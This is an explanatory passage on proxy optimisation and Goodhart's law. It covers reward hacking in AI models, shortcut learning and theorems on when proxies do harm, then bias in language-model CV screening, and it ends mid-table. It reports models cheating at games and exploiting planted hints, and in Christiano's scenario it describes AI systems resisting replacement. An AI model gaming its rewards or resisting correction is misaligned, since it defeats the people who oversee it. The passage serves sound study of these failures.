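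This all-or-nothing outcome depends on every hour being equally productive. With diminishing returns, most of the effort still goes to surface work, but not all of it. If points rise with the square root of the hours spent, and surface work still earns four times as many points as quality work for the same hours, the best split is 16 hours of surface work for every hour of quality work, or about 18.8 of the 20 hours.

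The tasks also have to compete with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula for the best bonus, which for a worker who is indifferent to risk becomes

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which a little more measured work raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work, and *C*₂₂ is the amount by which a little more unmeasured work raises that cost. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than *B*₁. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. A proxy whose pursuit makes the rest of the goal easier is therefore much safer than one that takes time away from it.

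Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. In the model, this is because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These studies show which contracts firms choose, but they don't directly show anyone moving effort from one task to another.

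Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. An output has *N* dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only *K* of them, and the system has limited effort. Each dimension has a true weight *w*, set by the developer's goals, and a weight *r* in the evaluation. The system acts on a mixture of the two, λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where λ measures how strongly the evaluation drives its behaviour. A dimension that the evaluation doesn't cover therefore has a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that such dimensions never receive more effort than they would under the true weights, and usually receive less.

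They also propose a distortion index, which is the weight the system acts on divided by the true weight. Suppose λ is 0.8, the developer gives accuracy a weight of 3 and pleasant tone a weight of 1, and the reward model gives them weights of 1 and 2. The index is then 0.47 for accuracy, 1.8 for tone and 0.2 for anything the reward model misses. So a dimension can get too little effort even when the evaluation covers it.

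When effort is equally productive in every dimension, Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of over-investment. This can't hold in general, because a fixed budget can't give every dimension more than its ideal share, even if every index exceeds 1. The ranking is more reliable, since the dimension with the highest index never gets less than its ideal effort and the one with the lowest never gets more.

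The meaning of "effort" is less clear for a language model. Wang and Huang write that "formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive", but a model does not set aside hours to check facts as a person might, and it uses about as much computation to produce a word of flattery as a word of proof. They require only that the model behave as if it were dividing a budget, and they suggest testing this by varying the budget and observing how the model allocates its tokens, the pieces of text it produces. The analogy is closest for systems that can vary how long they work on a task.

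There is some direct evidence that models cheat more when playing properly takes more effort relative to cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, which they could play properly or cheat at. The researchers made the games harder in five steps, for instance by adding disks to the tower, and left the same kinds of cheating available. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the game became harder. Each combination had only ten games, and a model that keeps failing also has more occasions to try something else, so saved effort may be only part of the explanation.

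### Features that are easy to learn

A network can also learn an easy substitute signal from examples, before anyone rewards its outputs. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues coined "shortcut learning" in 2020 for networks that learn superficial regularities instead of the intended task. Shah and colleagues traced it that same year to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to settle on the simplest function that fits their training data.

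A network can learn a shortcut even when another feature in the data is a better predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separated a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" describes experiments on artificial data with two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was never more reliable than the core feature, but the researchers could make it more available by amplifying it in the input. They then measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. Networks relied more on the amplified feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they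 relied on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had almost none.

A mathematical analysis of a very wide network with one hidden layer of a common non-linear type gave a matching result. The network's reliance on a feature depends on the product of the feature's strength in the input and a measure of how predictive it is, so extra strength can make up for lower accuracy. The derivation uses several approximations and is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

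Hermann and colleagues also trained a standard image classifier to distinguish water birds from land birds. In the training images, the bird itself indicated the right answer 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell far more than an optimal classifier's would. This result alone can't show that backgrounds are more available, because the argument would be circular: the network's reliance on backgrounds would be the only evidence of their availability. The researchers therefore tried making the background smaller or removing its colour. Both changes improved accuracy on the mismatched birds, as one would expect if availability had caused the problem.

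Newer work asks when the shortcut stops winning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. For a predictor *p* and *N* training examples, the part of the cost that depends on the predictor is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

*L* is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The predictor with the lowest total wins. A simple shortcut has a low *L* and a high *D*, so it wins when there are few examples and loses when there are many. The switch comes at

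*N* = (*L*_complex − *L*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better predictor takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per example. The shortcut has the lower total up to 900/0.45 = 2,000 examples, and the better predictor has the lower total after that. At 1,000 examples, the totals are 600 bits for the shortcut and 1,050 for the better predictor, and at 4,000 they are 2,100 and 1,200.

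Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and looked for the point at which scrambling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than scrambling another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

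More data did not always help. In a second set of experiments, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the label well in the training data but took many examples to learn. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape. With more, they switched to the watermarks, which would not help with images from other sources. The theory assumes that each candidate predictor uses separate features, whereas real networks mix features and shift between them gradually.

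These experiments used images, but language models can also use different features to predict the same text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists specific phrases, sentence patterns and style among these features, and gives a theoretical argument that transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn the easiest ones first. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) defines a feature's difficulty as the smallest number of examples a model needs to learn it to a given accuracy. This definition lets us compare a stylistic cue with a chain of reasoning, but the paper assumes, without demonstrating, that shortcuts are much easier to learn.

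Learning a shortcut can even help a network learn a better solution later. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it change the network little. The few examples that contradict it then have more influence on training, which in capable models can be enough to overcome the shortcut.

Both ways to stop a model from relying on a shortcut require labels that sometimes contradict the shortcut. If a screening tool learns from interviewers' approval, and interviewers approve of applicants because they row, the labels reinforce the shortcut no matter how many past applicants the employer adds to the training data. The cost labels in the American health-care case had the same problem.

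This problem is especially clear in reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, because the shortcut earns full reward every time. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) planted hints to the answer in a model's prompts. Some hints were direct, and others took one, two or three steps to work out. With direct hints, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional reasoning step delayed the model's use of the loophole, but it still ended up near the maximum reward in every condition.

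### Which signal wins

Selection favours the trait with the largest covariance with exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation pressure. Under light pressure, this is usually a trait that many but not all outputs have and that earns a higher average reward. Under heavy pressure, it is whatever the highest-scoring outputs have in common, however rare those outputs are. An engineer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling outputs from the starting model, scoring them and comparing those with and without the trait. The estimate becomes less reliable as the pressure rises, because it then depends on a handful of extreme outputs that a small sample may miss.

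If effort is the constraint, optimisation favours the signal that adds the most score per hour or unit of computation. The favoured signal can therefore change even when the scoring rule stays the same, as with the warm cover letter. Substitution should also get worse as the real task gets harder, and unscored qualities should suffer most.

A network trained on examples will rely on a simple feature until the errors it causes outweigh the difficulty of learning a better one. The number and variety of examples matter most here. A screening tool trained on two hundred past hires may do well enough by favouring applicants who rowed. With twenty thousand, including many rowers who failed and many non-rowers who thrived, it is more likely to learn something subtler, provided that the labels record how people actually did.

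These predictions can conflict. Optimisation should favour a loophole that takes almost no effort to use, but selection cannot spread it if the starting model never finds it by chance. A university's name is easy for a screening tool to learn but hard for applicants to fake.

The mechanisms can reinforce one another. Once a reward model has learned to give higher scores to neat formatting, selection quickly makes it more common, because the language model already formats many of its answers neatly. If careful reasoning also takes more computation, the language model gains little from it. Wang and colleagues call traits like neat formatting "survivor features" because they survive the compression into a score.

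## When pursuing a proxy does harm

An optimiser that favours the easiest signal can still advance the goal somewhat. An employer who hires the highest-scoring applicants will usually do better than one who hires at random, even if the scores are a poor measure of ability. Whether a proxy does harm depends mostly on the kind of error separating the score from the goal, and on what the optimiser gives up to raise the score.

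### Noise alone

Suppose an applicant's score *S* is her true fit *G* plus random noise *N*. Fit and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If she scores 4, the employer should expect her fit to be only 2. Fit and noise have the same distribution, so there is no reason to credit either with more than half of the score. For other variances, the predicted fit is

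E[*G* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*))

Anyone who selects on an inexact measure also selects for its errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as unavoidable and the most basic form of Goodhart's law.

The employer will be disappointed, but noise of this kind does no harm by itself, because predicted fit still rises with every point and the highest scorer remains the best choice. Noise can lead to a wrong choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a second applicant scores 3 on a longer test whose noise has a variance of only 0.25. Her predicted fit is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, compared with the first applicant's 2. An optimiser that compares raw scores will still pick the first applicant, and over many decisions it will tend to favour people whose fit the employer has measured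 badly.

Noise also weakens the link between score and fit among the highest scorers. When fit and noise have equal variances, about 47% of the applicants in the top 10% by score are also in the top 10% by fit. The overlap is about 27% for the top 1% and about 17% for the top 0.1%. For any two normally distributed quantities that are not perfectly correlated, it shrinks towards zero as the cutoff gets stricter. But 17% is far better than the 0.1% the employer would get by choosing at random.

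### Rare but large errors

The result changes if a few scores are badly wrong. Suppose that for one applicant in a hundred, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the tool misread the CV. The third column of the table gives the predicted fit in this case. The last column gives the predicted fit when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for everyone, but true fit has a standard deviation of 10 for one applicant in a hundred.

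| Score | Ordinary noise | Rare large errors | Rare large differences in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 |

If the tool makes rare but large errors, a score of 4 still probably comes from a correctly read CV, but a score of 6 has a 91% chance of coming from a misread one. The employer would do better to hire someone who scored 4 than someone who scored 8. An employer who had checked the tool only on ordinary applicants would have no warning of this.

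Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The example only resembles such a distribution, and only over the range in the table. If fit is normally distributed and the errors are truly heavy-tailed, predicted fit falls back to the average as the score grows without limit.

Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in training language models, the penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Suppose an output with a huge reward *R* has a tiny starting probability *p*, and training raises that probability to ε. The average reward rises by about ε*R*, while the divergence rises by only about ε log(ε/*p*). If rewards have a heavy enough tail, *R* grows much faster than log(1/*p*), so a model can gain a lot of reward with very little divergence. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024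 that, if the high rewards come from heavy-tailed errors, some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward with very little divergence and be no more useful than the starting model. They did not prove that ordinary training will find such models.

The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. An extreme score is then very good evidence of an extreme goal value, and selecting for higher scores keeps improving the result. Extreme scores and extreme goal values can also occur together because one success makes the next easier. Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles helped him get into films, and his film career helped him become governor of California. If such successes were independent, hardly anyone would have more than one.

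It is an open question which case describes the training of language models. Training one trait sometimes changes others. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If good traits are linked in the same way, training a model hard to be helpful might also make it more honest. But helpfulness might equally be linked to flattery, and a correlation among ordinary answers may not hold among the highest-scoring ones.

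### When the relationship itself changes

In the examples so far, the employer only selects from an existing pool, and the relationship between score and fit does not change. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which optimisation destroys the original relationship or moves into conditions where it no longer holds.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the optimiser reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Sometimes their model of that relationship was too simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching *t* hours of video a day gives a viewer a value of 6*t* − *t*². Among people who watch for up to an hour, the straight line 5*t* fits this curve to within 0.25, so a video service concludes that every hour adds 5. At six hours a day, the line predicts a value of 30 when the true value is 0. The service would need data on heavy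 viewers to correct this, because more data on light viewers would hardly help. In other cases, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the score or its causes instead of selecting. If the technology company in the email study gave everyone a tool that rewrote their messages in a house style, scores would rise without any improvement in fit, and they could no longer be used to tell who fits and who doesn't. This can happen even when the system is well understood. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a planner may have a perfect model of the wind and still make its predictions wrong by building enough windmills to slow the wind.

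In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own aims break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The rat farmers of Hanoi did so in response to a reward, but people can also exploit a selection rule that offers them no direct reward. For example, if a recruitment agency knows that an employer's tool favours rowers, it can place more clients by signing up more rowers.

These types often occur together but need different remedies. A longer test, for example, reduces noise but does nothing about applicants who have learned what scores well.

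### A feed with four things to care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to examine when optimising a proxy must eventually lower the true value. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and more of each is better, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The designer gives the optimiser a subset proxy, which covers only some attributes, and the optimiser moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy value.

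In one example, the designers of a service that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use revenue plus quality as the proxy.

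Suppose the service starts at (2, 2, 5, 5), with the attributes in that order, and none of them can fall below 0. These starting values and limits are invented. The squares add up to 58, so there is spare capacity. An optimiser that uses this up before it sacrifices anything would take the following path:

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5, 5) | 4 | 14 |
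| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy takes the service to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state. After that, revenue and quality can rise only if diversity and well-being fall. These trades reduce true value only slightly at first, but the losses grow steeply. Raising the proxy value from 12 to 14 lowers true value by 3.5 points, and raising it by the final 0.14 points lowers true value by almost 1.9 more.

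Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the true value it adds per unit of capacity it uses:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

Here *U* is the true value, *C* is the function that measures the use of capacity, and *sᵢ* is the level of the attribute. In this example the sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and quality but 0.1 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy covers the attributes most worth improving. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point the same proxy covers the attributes least worth improving.

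The basic model does not require the optimiser to use spare capacity first. It could go straight to (3, 3, 0, 0), which would raise the proxy from 4 to 6 and cut the true value from 14 to 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser may behave as badly as possible, the designer's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They get a better result by assuming an efficient optimiser, which lowers a neglected attribute only when doing so helps raise the proxy. If the proxy then covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. The designer can keep improving the true value by changing the proxy as the sensitivities change.

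### What the theorems establish

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the optimiser converges to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level there. If some diversity remained in that state, the service could give up a little of it and use the freed capacity to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the optimiser could not have finished.

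The argument depends on every improvement using up capacity. It is weaker when improving one thing makes another easier to improve, as when basic skills help pupils learn harder ones in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that the final state may not be bad. Neth gives an example where *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much capacity as a unit of *x* but is worth twice as much, so it is right to ignore *x*.

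The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least *u*. If this set is *compact*, which means that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction, a designer who keeps moving in one direction will eventually run out of resources or fall below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact for every *u* exactly when, for every *u* and every incomplete proxy, optimisation will eventually leave the true value at *u* or lower if any one neglected attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which optimisation algorithm the designer uses.

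The feed is a poor illustration of the last condition. Squares get larger again below zero, so a well-being of −5 would take up as much capacity as one of 5, although the theorems assume that lower levels always free capacity. Neth uses an example without this problem. It has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with a true value of *x* + *y*, a proxy of *x* alone, and the constraint

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

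If neither attribute can fall below 0, the optimiser ends with happiness *x* = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and beauty *y* = 0, for a true value of 4.25. The best feasible state has *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. If beauty can fall to −5, the optimiser ends with a true value of about −0.7, and if it can fall to −10, about −5.7. Happiness barely rises in either case, because *x* stays below log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 however low beauty falls.

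This dependence on the lower limit is Neth's first objection to the compactness condition. With a limit of 0, someone who starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4, ends up at 4.25, slightly better off than if they had done nothing, even though the condition holds. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6, ends up worse off. Compactness doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it takes no account of the starting point or of how low beauty can fall.

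The second objection is that compactness rules out any true value that is bounded below. If no state can be worth less than, say, −100, the set in the theorem includes every state that satisfies the resource constraint. This set extends forever towards lower levels of each attribute, so the condition fails, even though optimising a proxy may still ruin everything that people care about. The exclusion makes sense for a theorem about unlimited losses, since a bounded value can't fall without limit, but it makes the theorem a poor general account of when proxies do harm.

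### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one neglected attribute above its lowest level. By the first theorem, an optimiser that has finished maximising the proxy has driven all neglected attributes to their lowest levels, so it can't have reached the highest true value. The feed meets this condition, since its best state has a diversity and well-being of 5.

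*Actual Balance* holds if some neglected attribute starts above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the starting state. When it holds, optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

The feed at (2, 2, 5, 5) does not meet this second condition. With no well-being, the service could still reach about (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), worth 17.3, which is more than its starting value of 14. If it started at (4, 4, 5, 5), worth 18, the condition would hold, and optimisation would lower its value to 14.1.

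Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. A service that starts at (3, 3, 5, 5) has a value of 16, below 17.3, so it doesn't meet the condition, yet its value still falls to 14.1. This happens because the condition is based on losing one neglected attribute at a time, while the optimiser removes all of them. We can predict harm in such a case if every state with all the neglected attributes at their lowest levels is worse than the start.

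These conditions require less precise judgements than compactness does. Minimal Balance only requires people to recognise the best states, and Actual Balance only requires them to rank states as better or worse. This is useful when nobody can put numbers on community well-being.

When outcomes have numerical values, Neth defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable value minus the value the proxy leads to, which for the feed starting at (2, 2, 5, 5) is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value the proxy leads to, here 14 − 14.1 = −0.1. So the service ends up no worse than it began, but finding and pursuing the true goal instead would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 units of value.

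All of this describes the long run. As Neth acknowledges, the theorems don't establish how quickly an optimiser reaches the harmful region, and a weak optimiser may never get there. The true value may also fall from the start.

### More capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens as an AI system becomes more capable of optimising an objective that rewards outcomes rather than particular actions. The true reward in the paper always lies between −1 and 1, so Neth's objection about bounded values doesn't apply.

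Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A system that acts at random has no information about the world or what its designers want. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. A highly capable system that pursues a random objective is much more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between what these two systems would achieve.

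They argue that a real proxy must contain a great deal of information about the designers' preferences to keep a sufficiently capable system above the threshold. People's choices between pairs of outputs provide some of that information, but a complex environment may require an impractical amount. Limiting the system's capability, like stopping the feed at (5, 5, 5, 5), can avoid the catastrophe, and the right limit also gives better results than not using the system.

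The result assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises its proxy. It also assumes that almost all the outcomes a system would seek under an arbitrary objective are far worse than the present. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano extends the worry from single systems to society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Institutions already favour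 goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between measurable goals and others by testing far more strategies than people could.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice failing proxies and repair them. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to repair by reasoning, so the repairs also depend on trial and error and on something measurable. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People may really be getting richer at the same time, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Countries that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily.

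The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the scenario doesn't fit what economists know about delegating work to agents. He finds it plausible that when agents produce twice as much value, the losses from imperfect delegation also roughly double, which leaves the employer better off. Most economic models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would do worse with cleverer ones.

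The models Hanson relies on usually assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take. Losses can also be large in this literature. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a bonus for speed makes a builder's work worthless. To avoid this, the homeowner has to understand the problem in advance, which people in Christiano's scenario can no longer do. His scenario also doesn't require unusually large losses from each delegation. People could become richer overall and still lose most of their influence over the future to AI systems.

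*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) recounts how the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, later used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see the mistake before he ate anything, but the harm is much less obvious when a feed slowly reduces community well-being.

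Another objection is that an AI system able to manipulate regulators or hide crime could also understand vague instructions, so its designers wouldn't have to train it on crude measures. Christiano has answered that the systems may understand the world very well, but people still find them by trial and error, choosing among them by their measurable results. Nobody yet knows whether a system that has learned to do well on short, measurable tasks is more likely to extend that aim to longer ones or to learn to do what people really want.

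Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, identifies five things that could stop people from reversing the scenario once it has begun. Companies and governments that gave up their AI systems would lose ground to those that kept them, and people who profited would lobby against change. It might be unclear whether things were getting worse, since most easily defined measures would be rising. Society might no longer be able to function without the systems, and the systems might resist being replaced.

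Clarke gives the example of a police chief who knows that a predictive algorithm is biased but keeps it because reported crime would rise without it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah questions whether this illustrates the problem, because if the alternative is more crime, higher costs and human bias, the algorithm may be the better choice even after careful thought. Clarke accepts this but adds that using the algorithm now could make it harder to remove later. Shah thinks that if people get stuck with such systems, it will most likely be because they depend on them and because the systems resist change. As a precedent for dependence, Clarke cites the move to farming, which arguably made people's lives worse but became hard to undo once they had lost the skills to hunt and gather.

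## Scoring job applicants for cultural fit

Interviewers judged cultural fit by easy substitutes long before employers had software to do it. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, found that employers at elite professional service firms wanted competent people who also resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and self-presentation. They often cared more about shared culture than about productivity.

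The firms were partly responsible for this. According to Fortune (2012), they often told interviewers to look for intelligence, communication and social skills without explaining how to judge them. Interviewers therefore "use themselves as a proxy", as Rivera put it. Hobbies counted even though staff who worked 70 hours a week had almost no time for them.

The habit also favours applicants from wealthier families. Most of the evaluators came from well-off backgrounds and preferred activities common in those backgrounds. Less affluent students tend to focus on grades because they expect grades to matter more to employers.

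### A system with a culture-fit score

Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe software that scores culture fit explicitly. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to read an applicant's CV, technical assignment, answers to questions and public profiles. The model compares these with a description of the company's values under seven headings, such as collaboration, communication and ownership. It then gives the applicant a technical score, a culture score and a risk penalty, each between 0 and 1, and the software combines them:

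total = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk

Suppose β, the weight the employer gives to technical fit, is 0.7, and neither of two applicants has a risk penalty. One scores 0.8 for technical fit and 0.5 for culture, for a total of 0.71. The other scores 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 0.76, and ranks higher despite being the weaker engineer.

Some of the signals have little to do with culture or skill. The model treats long employment gaps and a lack of public evidence as warning signs, which could count against people who rarely post online. Applicants who answer in text instead of on video also score slightly lower, although about four in five applicants never send a video.

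Filatova and colleagues tested the system on 64 applicants for an engineering job. An experienced recruiter would have interviewed 21 of them. The system chose 16 of those 21, plus two whom the recruiter had rejected, and needed 1.70 hours per suitable candidate, against the recruiter's 3.33. Candidates counted as suitable if the recruiter approved of them, so the test can't show whether they would have fitted in. The researchers didn't check the culture score separately either. They acknowledge that the comparison inherits the recruiter's biases, and they leave tests of fairness to future work.

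### Hobbies and languages on anonymous CVs

Employers increasingly remove names and other personal details from CVs before scoring them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether the remaining details influence language models. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and excluded any that required a particular language or ethnicity. A language model wrote one neutral CV for each job, with small weaknesses so that scores could rise.

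The researchers then made 40 variants of each CV, changing nothing except to add a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each added section suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders, with five versions for each of the eight combinations. One Chinese man, for example, speaks English and Mandarin, belonged to a robotics club, repairs electronics as a volunteer and builds his own computers. One Malay woman speaks English and Malay, belonged to a Malay dance group, teaches children traditional dance and performs at weddings. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers compared the resulting 4,000 variants with the neutral CVs or scored them alongside the neutral CVs.

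The researchers first asked models to guess who the applicants were. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses members of a group and when it wrongly assigns people to that group. The scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed the added categories one at a time, always in the same order. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave these results:

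| Categories left on the CV | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. The score fell to 0.130 when the researchers removed them too, but they had already removed every other category, so the test doesn't show that deleting only languages would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or a temple would probably still reveal it. The model inferred gender from several weaker clues, of which activities added the most.

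A model can recognise a group without treating it differently, so Tan and colleagues also simulated two ways of hiring. In the first, a model chose between a variant and its neutral counterpart. The variant scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so variants would average 0.5 if the model had no preference. In gender-balanced occupations, Chinese variants averaged 0.648, Caucasian 0.608, Malay 0.593 and Indian 0.580. The models rewarded applicants for listing languages and interests, and rewarded some lists more than others.

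In the second simulation, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. On average, the groups did so for only about 30% of jobs, whereas an indifferent model would give all 41 CVs for a job the same score and put every group at the top every time. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. As in any best-of-*N* selection, small differences in score can decide who gets an interview.

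Chinese men ranked highest on average in both simulations. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The order was similar across models, though far from identical.

One possible explanation is that the additions indicate ability, since a robotics club may well be evidence of technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the direct comparisons with four models and 98 jobs, adding only the language line. The CVs that listed Mandarin did best with all four models, but the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from a negligible 0.008 to 0.133. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because about 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could be useful in a job whose advertisement doesn't ask for it.

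When the models had to explain themselves in two or three sentences before deciding, the average gap between groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in the direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring. But some models improved while others got worse, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations increase the bias, but an employer can't rely on them to remove it.

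Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details. They caution that the results measure how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in practice. Their prompts also asked how well a CV matched the job and never mentioned cultural fit.

### Advertisements that ask for fit

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, examined the effect of mentioning fit in the job advertisement itself. Both work for Recruit, a Japanese recruitment company. They prepared 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair for the same job title. One version used inclusive language and often welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which they adapted from the cues Rivera had found in interviews.

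Six small, freely downloadable models then rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. The prompt gave the candidate's race and almost nothing else.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Fit-oriented wording | Fall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 | 0.742 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 | 0.758 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 | 0.646 |
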